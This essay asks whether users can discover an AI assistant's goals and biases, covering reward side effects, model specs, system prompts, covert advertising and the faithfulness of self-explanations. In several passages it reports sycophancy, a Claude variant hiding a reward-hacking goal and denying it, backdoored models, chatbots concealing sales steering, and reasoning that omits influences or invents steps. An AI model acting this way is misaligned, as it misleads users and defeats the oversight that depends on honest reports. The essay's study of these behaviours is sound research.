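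With GPT-5.4, the numbers rose further, and a second investigation found that the goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, so its mentions per response were about 78 times as high as for everything else (66.7/2.5 against 33.3/97.5). Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference, but the passages that OpenAI published don't mention creatures.

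The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to help compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures in them. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the score, one would expect a figure nearer half.

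OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from answers given without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, the investigators compared answers with and without the prompt during training. Goblins became more common in both, by nearly the same proportion. All the personalities share one set of weights, so training that makes a Nerdy answer more likely also changes the weights that produce the other answers.

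OpenAI also describes a loop that could make the habit grow from one model to the next:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly scored answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. The model writes goblins more often in later training.
4. Engineers use some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes goblins more likely again.

The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, as we would expect from the loop. The loop's last two steps are simple enough that other researchers have used something like them on purpose. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), they told a small model always to mention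 a goblin, gave it 10,000 ordinary requests, and kept only the answers that complied, to use as training data for instilling the habit.

A tic like this is probably not a goal. OpenAI's figures give no evidence that the models steered conversations towards goblins, or that a model prevented from using one kind of metaphor found another way to mention them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports the closest thing to a counterexample. When Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters, the result looked a lot more like a goblin, but poor drawing is enough to explain that.

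There might have been a goal behind the tic, though. The reward was supposed to encourage playfulness, and perhaps the models learned to be playful and used goblins as an easy way to do it. The raccoons and pigeons suggest that training had reinforced something broader than one word. Word counts can't show whether the models had learned such a goal, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* warns against reading much into raw frequency because some repetition is useful. A better test would be to forbid all creatures and see whether another kind of whimsy replaced them.

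So the goblins are weak evidence that training creates goals, but good evidence of how widely a reward can affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI applied a score in one narrow setting, and it changed what its models wrote everywhere else, which nobody intended. A similar error that favoured familiar hotel chains could have spread in the same way. It would have been much harder to notice than a goblin in a reply about tax returns, because a well-known hotel at the top of a list doesn't look out of place.

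OpenAI's investigators found the cause without reading the model's weights. They counted words, sorted the counts by personality, compared scores, followed the habit through training and searched the fine-tuning data. Søgaard's point that nobody can trace how individual examples formed individual weights still holds, but the investigators only needed to know which reward was responsible, and OpenAI had the records to find out. Users noticed the goblins, but they had no such records and couldn't have compared the scores of two answers they never saw.

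The search took much longer than the one in April 2025, when the flattery was plain within three days of the release starting. OpenAI had measured the goblin mentions by November 2025 but retired the Nerdy personality only in March 2026, after the second investigation. It then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and when OpenAI's employees tried it in Codex, they immediately noticed that it often mentioned goblins. OpenAI added an instruction, which The Decoder quotes: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The instruction allows an exception when the creature is clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a short command that starts Codex without the instruction.

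## What users can learn from published rules and from use

Users couldn't have traced the goblins to their cause, but outsiders have some ways to learn about an assistant's tendencies. They can read the company's published account of how the assistant should behave, read the system prompt if someone has released or leaked it, or use the assistant and draw their own conclusions.

### What the companies say they intend

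Since 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision on 18 August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle false premises and relate to teenagers. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, counts only these two companies as having published such a document. Google DeepMind wrote rules for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, but Chan finds it unclear whether they still apply to the company's models.

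The Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority. A user can normally have the assistant insult them for fun, but nobody can override the rule against helping to build a bomb. The Model Spec also contains promises about OpenAI's own conduct, and the company's March 2026 post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* highlights two. OpenAI says it will never use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise the assistant's objectivity. It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

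The promise about revenue helps the traveller who suspects that her assistant favours hotels that pay commission. If ChatGPT did this, OpenAI couldn't claim that the assistant was working as intended. The company makes a similar case for publishing the document, saying that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

The promise isn't enough for her to conclude that ChatGPT treats all hotels alike. OpenAI says the Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and doesn't claim that its models already behave this way. It says training can lag behind a revision, can accidentally teach something the document rules out, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, as the program that ran past the coin did.

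OpenAI treats accidental mismatches between its models' behaviour and its Model Spec as serious bugs, and says it resolves them by changing one or the other. Sometimes changing the text will be right, because the model behaved sensibly and the rule was badly written. But a reader who sees that the model and the document now agree doesn't know which one changed. Chan has a related worry, that a company might respond to public criticism by revising its document without changing the model.

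Mor, Abend and colleagues point out that Anthropic wrote its 84-page constitution mainly for Claude. OpenAI says its *Model Spec* (2025) is chiefly for people, although after an overview it consisted of direct instructions to the model. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution in training to produce example data and rank responses. The constitution relies more on reasoning from principles than on fixed rules, though it keeps a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. This may suit a model that meets unfamiliar requests, but it gives the traveller less to check. Honest people are more likely to disagree about which three hotels a thoughtful adviser would have listed than about whether an assistant has broken a ban.

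*Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values before Anthropic had published it. The document wasn't in the system prompt, but Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used it in training, and Anthropic officially released it in January. Outsiders rarely recover even part of a training text, and without Askell's confirmation nobody could have been sure that the model hadn't made it up.

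### Rules that collide

Even a model that followed its published rules perfectly would be somewhat unpredictable, because the rules sometimes conflict. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split the Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to search for pairs that no reply could satisfy together. They compared only rules of equal authority, since higher-authority rules override lower ones. The search produced 13 candidate pairs, and the researchers confirmed five by hand.

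In one of the five, a user supplies faulty code, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. Under one rule, the assistant should leave alone whatever the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code meant to be run should run. The assistant breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't. Another of the five concerns flattering reassurance. OpenAI's staff responded well to the report and began internal discussions.

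The five conflicts found among 405 rules are a minimum, because the researchers confirmed only what their method found. Anthropic also looked for problems by giving a range of models more than 300,000 invented scenarios in which values conflict. In over 70,000 of them, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Violations of the companies' documents were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, which Anthropic takes as a sign of gaps or contradictions in the texts. Xie and colleagues doubt that disagreement alone is good evidence of this, since differences in training may also explain it. Either way, the document is a poor guide for users in those cases.

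### How closely the models follow the documents

Researchers have begun to measure how closely models follow their companies' published rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) set a deliberately low bar by testing whether a company's model satisfies the company's own rules when the same model does the judging. They wrote 20 test requests for each of 118 statements from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's documents, using the Sparrow rules for Google. Anthropic's model met its company's rules 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

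Those models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and their scores are less useful than one finding about method. Most models did badly on a rule about preventing imminent harm. Ahmed and colleagues found that the judges had marked replies down for explaining how to perform CPR. Those replies might have saved a life, but the rule asked for a disclaimer and general advice. A low score can come from a badly worded rule as well as from a fault in the model.

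OpenAI published its own compliance figures in March 2026, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Guo and Wolfe tested models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that some of the improvement is an artefact, because they judged older models by a version of the document revised after those models were trained.

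They also warn readers not to read too much into the absolute scores. The requests are everyday ones, none is designed to trick the model, and the mix doesn't reflect how people use ChatGPT, so a score of 87 per cent doesn't mean that 13 in every 100 conversations go wrong. The test is also too coarse for a user who cares about one promise, since 596 requests spread over 225 clauses average fewer than three each.

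GPT-4o did much worse on a harsher test. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested the models on each rule in four ways: as a direct request, within a scenario, as a borderline case and under adversarial pressure. They report that GPT-4o failed 70.7 per cent of the hard constraints that OpenAI's document places on it, while one Claude model failed none of its own hard constraints and another failed 9.1 per cent. The main judge of the responses was also a Claude model.

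Rhodes and Singer checked how much the judge mattered by having two models from other companies rescore the same replies. The models' ranking stayed the same, but one model's score changed by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone choosing between assistants can therefore trust a ranking more than any single score. After allowing for some documents being harder to follow than others, Rhodes and Singer also found no clear sign that models follow their own maker's document better than anyone else's.

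None of this would answer the traveller's question, because a researcher testing a promise not to favour revenue has to know which answers earn the company money, and outsiders usually don't. Chan adds that a company with an objectionable aim is unlikely to publish it, so even a perfect score wouldn't rule one out. He wants companies to report how well models follow each rule after release and to describe serious violations publicly, but he concedes that pressure to show good results could tempt them to write vaguer rules.

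### What a system prompt gives away

The system prompt is closer to the product than a behaviour document is, because it is part of every conversation. Most providers keep it confidential, and many tell the assistant not to reveal it. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation*, accept that there can be decent reasons for this, such as making safety measures harder to bypass. They collected 1,309 prompts, of which only 32 came from official channels. The rest came from public collections, which include prompts that users had extracted from assistants. Readers of a leaked prompt generally cannot tell whether it is complete or current.

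When a company publishes its prompts, users can see decisions they would otherwise have to guess at. Anthropic releases the prompts for its Claude apps, and Neumann and colleagues found that within a few months the company went from permitting some sexual or violent fiction to ruling out all graphic examples. A novelist whose assistant suddenly began refusing to write such scenes could have found the reason in a few minutes.

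xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing Grok's prompts after an embarrassment. On 14 May 2025 Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political subject. The company promised to put the prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also said it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

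In July Grok adopted racist personas and posted antisemitic comments. This time outsiders could follow the edits, and Neumann and colleagues reproduce several from a single week. On 9 July xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Three days later it restored a similar permission in different words. On 15 July it told Grok to reach its own conclusions, without relying on what Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said, and removed a passage that allowed vulgarity.

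Neumann and colleagues write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July episode, and Chan also calls the change unauthorised, but that wording seems to come from the May episode. In its apology of 12 July, xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds the bot, which had brought old instructions back into use, including one to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. The distinction affects who is to blame, because a faulty release is the company's fault rather than one person's misconduct. The line deleted on 9 July had also been in the published file, so xAI had been willing to make at least that instruction public.

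Readers of Grok's published prompts could date a change in wording and compare it with a change in the bot's behavior. But they had to trust that the file on GitHub was the text the bot received. Chan suggests hardware-signed attestation, in which the machine that runs the assistant would issue a cryptographic signature. Outsiders could check the signature to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. This might slow the service down, and Chan thinks a company may not adopt it unless its rivals do too.

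Even a verified prompt would not show how training had affected the model. Someone who read OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins would learn that there had been a problem with goblins, but not what had caused it.

### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 users about their views on system prompts. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100 on average, and about 44 per cent used AI at least daily. The researchers first explained system prompts with real examples from Anthropic and xAI. They then asked participants to weigh benefits and risks by dividing up 100 points, and to say what they would want to see and change.

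Of the participants, 43 per cent already knew that such prompts existed, 45 per cent had suspected it, and 12 per cent had been wholly unaware. Nearly everyone saw benefits, chiefly safety and accuracy, and 84 per cent saw risks. Participants gave the most points to the risk that a company would build a biased view of the world into the assistant. Several suspected that companies would shape answers to suit themselves, which is close to the traveller's worry.

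Among respondents, 68 per cent definitely wanted some transparency, 21 per cent said it depended on the situation and 11 per cent wanted none. However, 73 per cent thought security risks were a valid objection to publication. Respondents most often wanted the information at first use, after an update or in the settings. While 79 per cent supported user control, only 8 per cent wanted to edit the prompt freely. More preferred to set preferences or choose from ready-made options.

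The sample is small and consists of fairly confident users. The researchers had just told them about hidden instructions and shown them a list of reasons to want the instructions disclosed, which probably explains some of their enthusiasm. People who want to be able to read the instructions may also never do so, just as many accept a website's terms without reading them. Still, most participants had already known or guessed that companies instruct their assistants in advance.

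They had less idea how far those instructions explain the behaviour they see. Neumann and colleagues note that users may mistake a behaviour for a fixed characteristic of the model when it comes from a line in the prompt that the provider could delete the same day.

De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, propose an explanation for why people mistakenly see intentions behind an assistant's words. They compare the user to someone at a magic show, who knows there is a trick but is enchanted anyway because she can't work out how it is done. They argue that the fluency of the replies and the opacity of the system together lead people to credit an assistant with purposes. The idea goes back to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist and left many users feeling understood. De Santis and Rizzi base their account on theory and their own encounters with chatbots,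 and they say that they haven't tried to measure the effect. If they are right, users of an opaque assistant assume it has the motives they would expect of a person who talked that way, so they take a helpful tone as a sign of a helpful aim.

### Sponsors in the answer

A sponsor could profit from that. At the start of 2026, companies took different positions on advertising in assistants. In February, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the assistant wrote. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would have no influence on its replies. Google already showed advertisements alongside AI-written answers in its search engine, but in January its executives said they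 had no plans to bring them to the Gemini app. Microsoft had put labelled advertisements in its assistant since 2023. In August 2025, Musk told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions.

Users can easily see a labelled advertisement under a reply, and they know roughly how to discount it, but a sponsor's influence on the reply itself is harder to notice. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues tested 179 people with a chatbot that could weave personalised product advertisements into its answers. Some participants got no advertisements, some got labelled ones and some got unlabelled ones. They struggled to detect the advertising, and they rated the replies with unlabelled advertisements more highly. Once the researchers told them about it, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

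*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. About 2,000 participants picked an e-book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot, and the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the chatbot promoted the sponsored books, roughly three in five people chose one. When the search page only gave those books better positions, fewer than one in four did, close to the one in five expected by chance. Most people didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference to their choices. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, almost nobody detected the steering.

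The results show that user satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant isn't doing this. They don't establish that any commercial assistant is, because those researchers instructed their chatbots to sell and an e-book is a low-stakes purchase. A ChatGPT user has to rely on OpenAI's promise about the answers themselves, and the company could break that promise without her noticing.

### Learning from use

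People learn about most products by using them, without reading about them. A driver, for example, finds out that a car pulls to the left. The same is partly true of AI assistants. Frequent users learn which tasks an assistant does badly and how wordy it is. In April 2025, they recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it.

This kind of learning works when users can see the product's failures for themselves. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after purchase. Their best-known example is a car repair, where the customer can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a traveller who books the recommended hotel in Lisbon finds out on the first night if the room is damp, but she doesn't find out that the assistant left a better room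 across the road off its list.

She could look for a pattern instead, but one person makes too few requests. Suppose a neutral assistant would put a partner hotel first 30 per cent of the time, because partners are common, and a biased one would do so 45 per cent of the time. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real bias), she would need about 60 searches to tell them apart. At four trips a year, that would take 15 years. She would also have to know which hotels were partners and what the neutral share was. The company would have to leave the assistant unchanged throughout, whereas GPT-4o's flattering version lasted less than a week.

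Users can pool their experience and together make 60 searches quickly. The public caught the flattery and the goblins in roughly this way, because both were strange enough for people to post about. But a list of three decent hotels gives users no reason to post, and each user sees a different list.

Pooling also fails when users like the fault. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with people on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving someone. One set of cases came from a forum where strangers judge whether the writer of a post was in the wrong. When the forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer about half the time.

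The researchers then ran experiments in which people read or received either flattering or more critical replies. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. Those who got the flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Yet participants judged the two versions to be about equally objective.

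That last result counts heavily against the claim that users come to know an assistant by experience. These people had just talked to it about a subject on which they were the experts, and they still didn't recognise that it was siding with them. The study doesn't quite contradict the events of April 2025, when users did complain about GPT-4o, because its flattery had become extravagant. Users seem to notice flattery when it is excessive and to enjoy it when it is milder. A company that treats their satisfaction as a sign of quality will be inclined to keep the milder flattery, as OpenAI's experience with the thumbs-up button suggests.

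## Whether an assistant can explain its own goals

Instead of running 60 searches, the traveller could ask the assistant why it put the partner hotel first. A scripted bot couldn't answer unless a designer had written an answer. A language-model assistant almost always gives an answer, and it usually sounds sensible. It might write that the hotel is near the river, has excellent reviews and costs less than 120 euros. All of this can be true without being the reason the assistant put the hotel first.

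Researchers call an explanation faithful when the factors it names are the ones that produced the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation coherent, and from utility, which is whether it helps them achieve their goals. The explanation about the river is plausible, and it is useful to anyone who likes rivers, but it is faithful only if location, reviews and price decided the ranking. If commission also played a part, the explanation misleads her even though every statement in it is true.

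A user may take three different things for an explanation. If she asks why the assistant did something, it writes a self-explanation after the event. Some products also display a reasoning model's chain of thought. If she asks how the assistant generally behaves ("Do you favour hotels that pay you?"), it gives a self-report, a description of its own tendencies. Researchers have tested all three and found that each fails in a different way.

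### Carrying the one

A clear example of a false self-explanation involves simple addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) describes part of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, when it adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes in parallel. One roughly estimates the total, and the other works out the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. The model needs both to get the answer. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

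When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The method it used and the one it described both give 95, so the correct answer is no evidence that the explanation is accurate. The model probably wasn't concealing anything. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to work out its own way of doing them. Ordinary pretraining doesn't check whether the explanation matches the calculation.

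The evidence that the model adds this way goes beyond one sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the component that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that wasn't about arithmetic. One example was a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The component helped the model predict the publication year, 1995, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers swapped in the component for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An intervention like this is better evidence of what causes the model's answer than the model's own account.

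The researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the requests they tried, and they published their successes. The addition example therefore shows that a self-explanation can be false, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

They also looked at problems where the model writes out its steps. On one that required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched those they could see inside the model. On another, which required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to the suggested answer. The evidence that the model skipped the calculation is weaker, because their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes and could have missed it.

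### Reasons that anyone can check

Perhaps users shouldn't expect an assistant's explanation to report what caused its behavior. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, accepts that language models often construct their explanations after the decision, and warns that mistaking these for a record of the model's reasoning leads to misplaced trust. He proposes judging them as public justifications, by asking whether their reasons are intelligible and good. He is writing about machines that make moral decisions, such as a driverless bus, but the proposal applies to assistants too.

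Asking an assistant to explain itself works well for many questions. If it advises someone not to take two medicines together and gives the reason, a pharmacist can check that reason, and how the model arrived at it hardly matters.

The proposal works badly for hotels. Perhaps fifteen of the forty hotels in the search results are pleasant, well reviewed and under 120 euros, so the assistant could soundly justify choosing any of the fifteen. A bias towards partner hotels would affect which of them it chose. The assistant's reasons can show the traveller that the hotel is acceptable, but not that the assistant chose it for her sake.

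She could look for the cause without relying on the assistant's words. Sun describes methods that delete, mask or replace parts of the input, one at a time, and measure how the output changes. The traveller can do a crude version of this herself. If she asked for a hotel near the river, she can leave out the river and send the request several times, since the replies vary. If the same hotel keeps coming first, the river probably wasn't the reason. But she can change only the words she typed, not the commission in the search results or an instruction in the system prompt, which are the causes she suspects.

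### Reasoning written before the answer

A model's chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written after the answer, because the model writes the chain of thought first and computes the answer from text that includes it. The reasoning can therefore be part of what causes the answer, but it can still leave out something that mattered.

Researchers test for omissions by planting a cause. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then give it the same question with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model chose B before and chooses C now, the hint has probably changed its answer. The researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether it acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

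F = (runs whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (runs in which the hint changed the answer)

In tests published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which range from 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. He reports 41,832 runs, which would be the total if each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind.

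The acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They are not good evidence of progress since 2025, because the models differ, and the questions and the way the researchers judged an acknowledgement may differ too. Still, the highest rate suggests that a reasoning model does not necessarily omit most of what influences it.

The kind of hint also mattered. Across the models, the reasoning acknowledged sycophancy hints, which appeal to the opinion of the user or some authority, only 53.9 per cent of the time. It acknowledged consistency hints, which suggest that the model has already given a certain answer, 35.5 per cent of the time. The reasoning therefore often left out the fact that someone else's opinion had changed the answer. This is close to the fault that users found in GPT-4o, and a person asking for advice would particularly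 want to know about such an influence.

If the assistant's reasoning doesn't mention commission, how much that should reassure the traveller depends on how often the assistant acknowledges such influences when they are present. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that commission affected the ranking, and that the reasoning never mentions commission when it played no part. If her assistant acknowledges such influences 40 per cent of the time, silence should lower her estimate to about 20 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.88). If it acknowledges them 90 per cent of the time, silence should lower her estimate to about 4 per cent (0.03 ÷ 0.73). She doesn't know her assistant's rate, so she can't tell how much its silence should reassure her.

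Even those figures are too favorable, because Young put the causes in the prompt, where the model could refer to them in its reasoning. If a bias came from the judges who scored answers in training, the conversation would contain nothing about it. Young also used exam questions, and nobody knows whether the rates hold for shopping questions.

Visible reasoning may also become less common. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which makes that reasoning a less dependable guide.

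### Describing a trained behaviour

An assistant's self-report may repeat statements about itself that the company trained it to make, such as "I have no financial interest in your choice". Or the model may somehow be able to describe tendencies it acquired in training that nobody described to it. The traveller could learn something the company hadn't decided to tell her only from the second kind of self-report.

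Betley, Bao and colleagues tested for this ability in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) by fine-tuning models on examples that displayed a behaviour without describing it. In one set, the model always took the riskier option in decisions about money, and in another it wrote code with security holes. Afterwards the models could describe the behaviour, and one that had learned to write faulty code stated that its code was insecure. This is evidence against the view that self-reports only repeat what people have written about AI, because the training examples contained no such statement.

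The ability had limits. Some of the models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They could sometimes tell that they had one, but by default they couldn't state the trigger. An assistant that favoured partner hotels only for business trips might likewise hint that something was odd without identifying business trips as the trigger. The researchers could also check each report because they had trained the behaviour into the model themselves, and each model had just been trained intensively on one thing. A commercial assistant has countless tendencies from many stages of training, and nobody has a list of them to check its reports against.

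A model may also fail to report a tendency because of its training. Anthropic describes a variant of Claude that its researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models. The variant was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, although the researchers found signs of it inside the model. A denial from such a model would look the same as a denial from an honest one.

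Neither experiment tests whether a model can detect its own internal state while it is working. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who also led the research on the sum, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, then added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when he injected it at the best place and strength. When he injected nothing, the model almost never claimed to notice anything, so the successes weren't lucky guesses.

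Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the traveller's question. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model apologised and called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern that represents bread to the model's activity from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended and made up a reason.

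The model's answer depended on something inside it, so it seems to have had some access to its earlier state. But it invented the reason it gave, because Lindsey had put the word there. A single reply can therefore contain both partial access and invented reasons, and a user cannot tell them apart. Lindsey's more capable models tended to do better, so newer ones may improve on 20 per cent, but they would have to improve a great deal before a user could rely on their answers.

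### Claude's admission of bias

In December 2026, a confession by Claude attracted attention as evidence about how Anthropic had trained it. John Menadue, a former Australian diplomat who founded the journal Pearls and Irritations, had asked Claude to summarise a report on media coverage of Gaza by Francesca Albanese, the United Nations special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. The journalist Jonathan Cook writes that Claude attacked Albanese's character instead. When Menadue questioned it, Claude replied that its training on Western media and US government framing had given it "a form of structural bias". It added that the error was not a one-off, and advised him to treat its first response on such subjects with caution.

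Cook (2026) claims more in his headline, *Anthropic's Claude AI confesses it's been trained to protect Israel*, than Claude does in the words he quotes. "Trained to protect" suggests that somebody at Anthropic intended the result. Claude described a lopsided collection of text, which could produce a bias nobody intended, much as the goblins spread without anyone wanting them. It also mentioned a pressure not to be seen taking sides against powerful states, but didn't claim that anyone had instructed it to defend one.

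In the article itself, Cook is more careful. He says it is dangerous to think of Claude as some readers had, admiring its capacity to reflect on itself. He attributes the admission to sycophancy, since Menadue had shown that he wanted to know why the answer was skewed, and Claude obliged. Yet Cook also relies on the admission, describing Claude's training data as heavily skewed "as it admits above" and calling exchanges like this one "brief moments of transparency". It is hard to hold both views, because if Claude wrote what Menadue seemed to want, it might have written much the same whether or not it was true.

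The admission contains several claims with different levels of support. One concerns what Claude learned from. Claude's training text is probably mostly in English and mostly Western, but Claude has no inventory of it to consult. Many people have written that language models learn mainly from Western sources, and a model can repeat the point without inspecting anything. Cook unintentionally illustrates this when he quotes Google's Gemini giving a similar explanation of DeepSeek, which another company built and about which Gemini has no inside knowledge.

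Claude also claimed that this text caused the reply about Albanese. Like a model's claim that it carried the one, this explanation is plausible and may be correct, but the model's fluency isn't evidence either way. Criticism of her in search results, if Claude searched, or in a news article in the conversation could also have caused the reply. Claude's claim that the bias is structural is about its replies in general, which one conversation can't establish. Its prediction that Menadue would get the same response if he started again is easy to test by starting again twenty times and counting how often that happens.

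Menadue's first exchange is still evidence. If Cook describes it accurately, a user asked for a summary and got an attack on the report's author, which is a failure regardless of the cause or what Claude later wrote about it.

People with different complaints have obtained similar confessions. In *Claude's apology* (Brady), a blogger objects that Claude argued that employers should consider systemic bias and discrimination. Claude agrees with him, apologises for its own bias and offers a more balanced view. *When AI "Confesses"*, by ozsheri, a writer in Israel, discusses an essay in which ChatGPT appeared to admit bias. The writer finds it entirely plausible that AI systems reproduce antisemitic framing, but argues that a confession establishes only that a model can articulate arguments about bias when prompted.

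An assistant's admission of bias is evidence of bias only to the extent that a biased assistant would admit it more often than an unbiased one. Suppose that, under persistent questioning, a biased assistant admits bias 90 per cent of the time and an unbiased one 80 per cent. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should, after reading the admission, put the chance of bias at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. These rates are invented, and no one has measured the real ones for Claude. But the models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with users far more readily than people did, so the gap between the two rates may well be small.

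Comparing many of an assistant's answers is a better way to look for bias than asking it whether it is biased. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, submitted 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. The stories tended to give men plans and ambitions, and women emotions and caring roles. In Menadue's case, a researcher could ask Claude to summarise reports by other UN rapporteurs, on other countries and with other conclusions, and count how often it criticises the author instead of summarising the report.

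She would also need a standard for an unbiased reply, since people on opposite sides will disagree about what one looks like. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes one that people can test. On a controversial subject, as many people as possible on each side should find the answer fair to their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. An answer that 60 per cent of each side accepts is better than one that 50 per cent of each side accepts. An answer that 90 per cent of one side and 30 per cent of the other accept fails, even if its facts are accurate. A summary is easier to judge, because readers of any opinion can compare it with the report.

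These methods find a pattern but don't by themselves trace it to the training text. The Slovenian article *Resnica o AI* describes a May 2026 study that looked at both. In open collections of training text, media directed by the Chinese state appeared 41 times as often as Chinese-language Wikipedia. Models also gave answers noticeably more favourable to the Chinese authorities when asked the same political question in Chinese instead of English. The two findings are consistent, but they don't prove that the training text caused the favourable answers. The researchers could count the sources because those collections are public. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Claude, so outsiders might establish that it treats some authors worse than others and still have to guess why.

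## What designers can find out by looking inside the model

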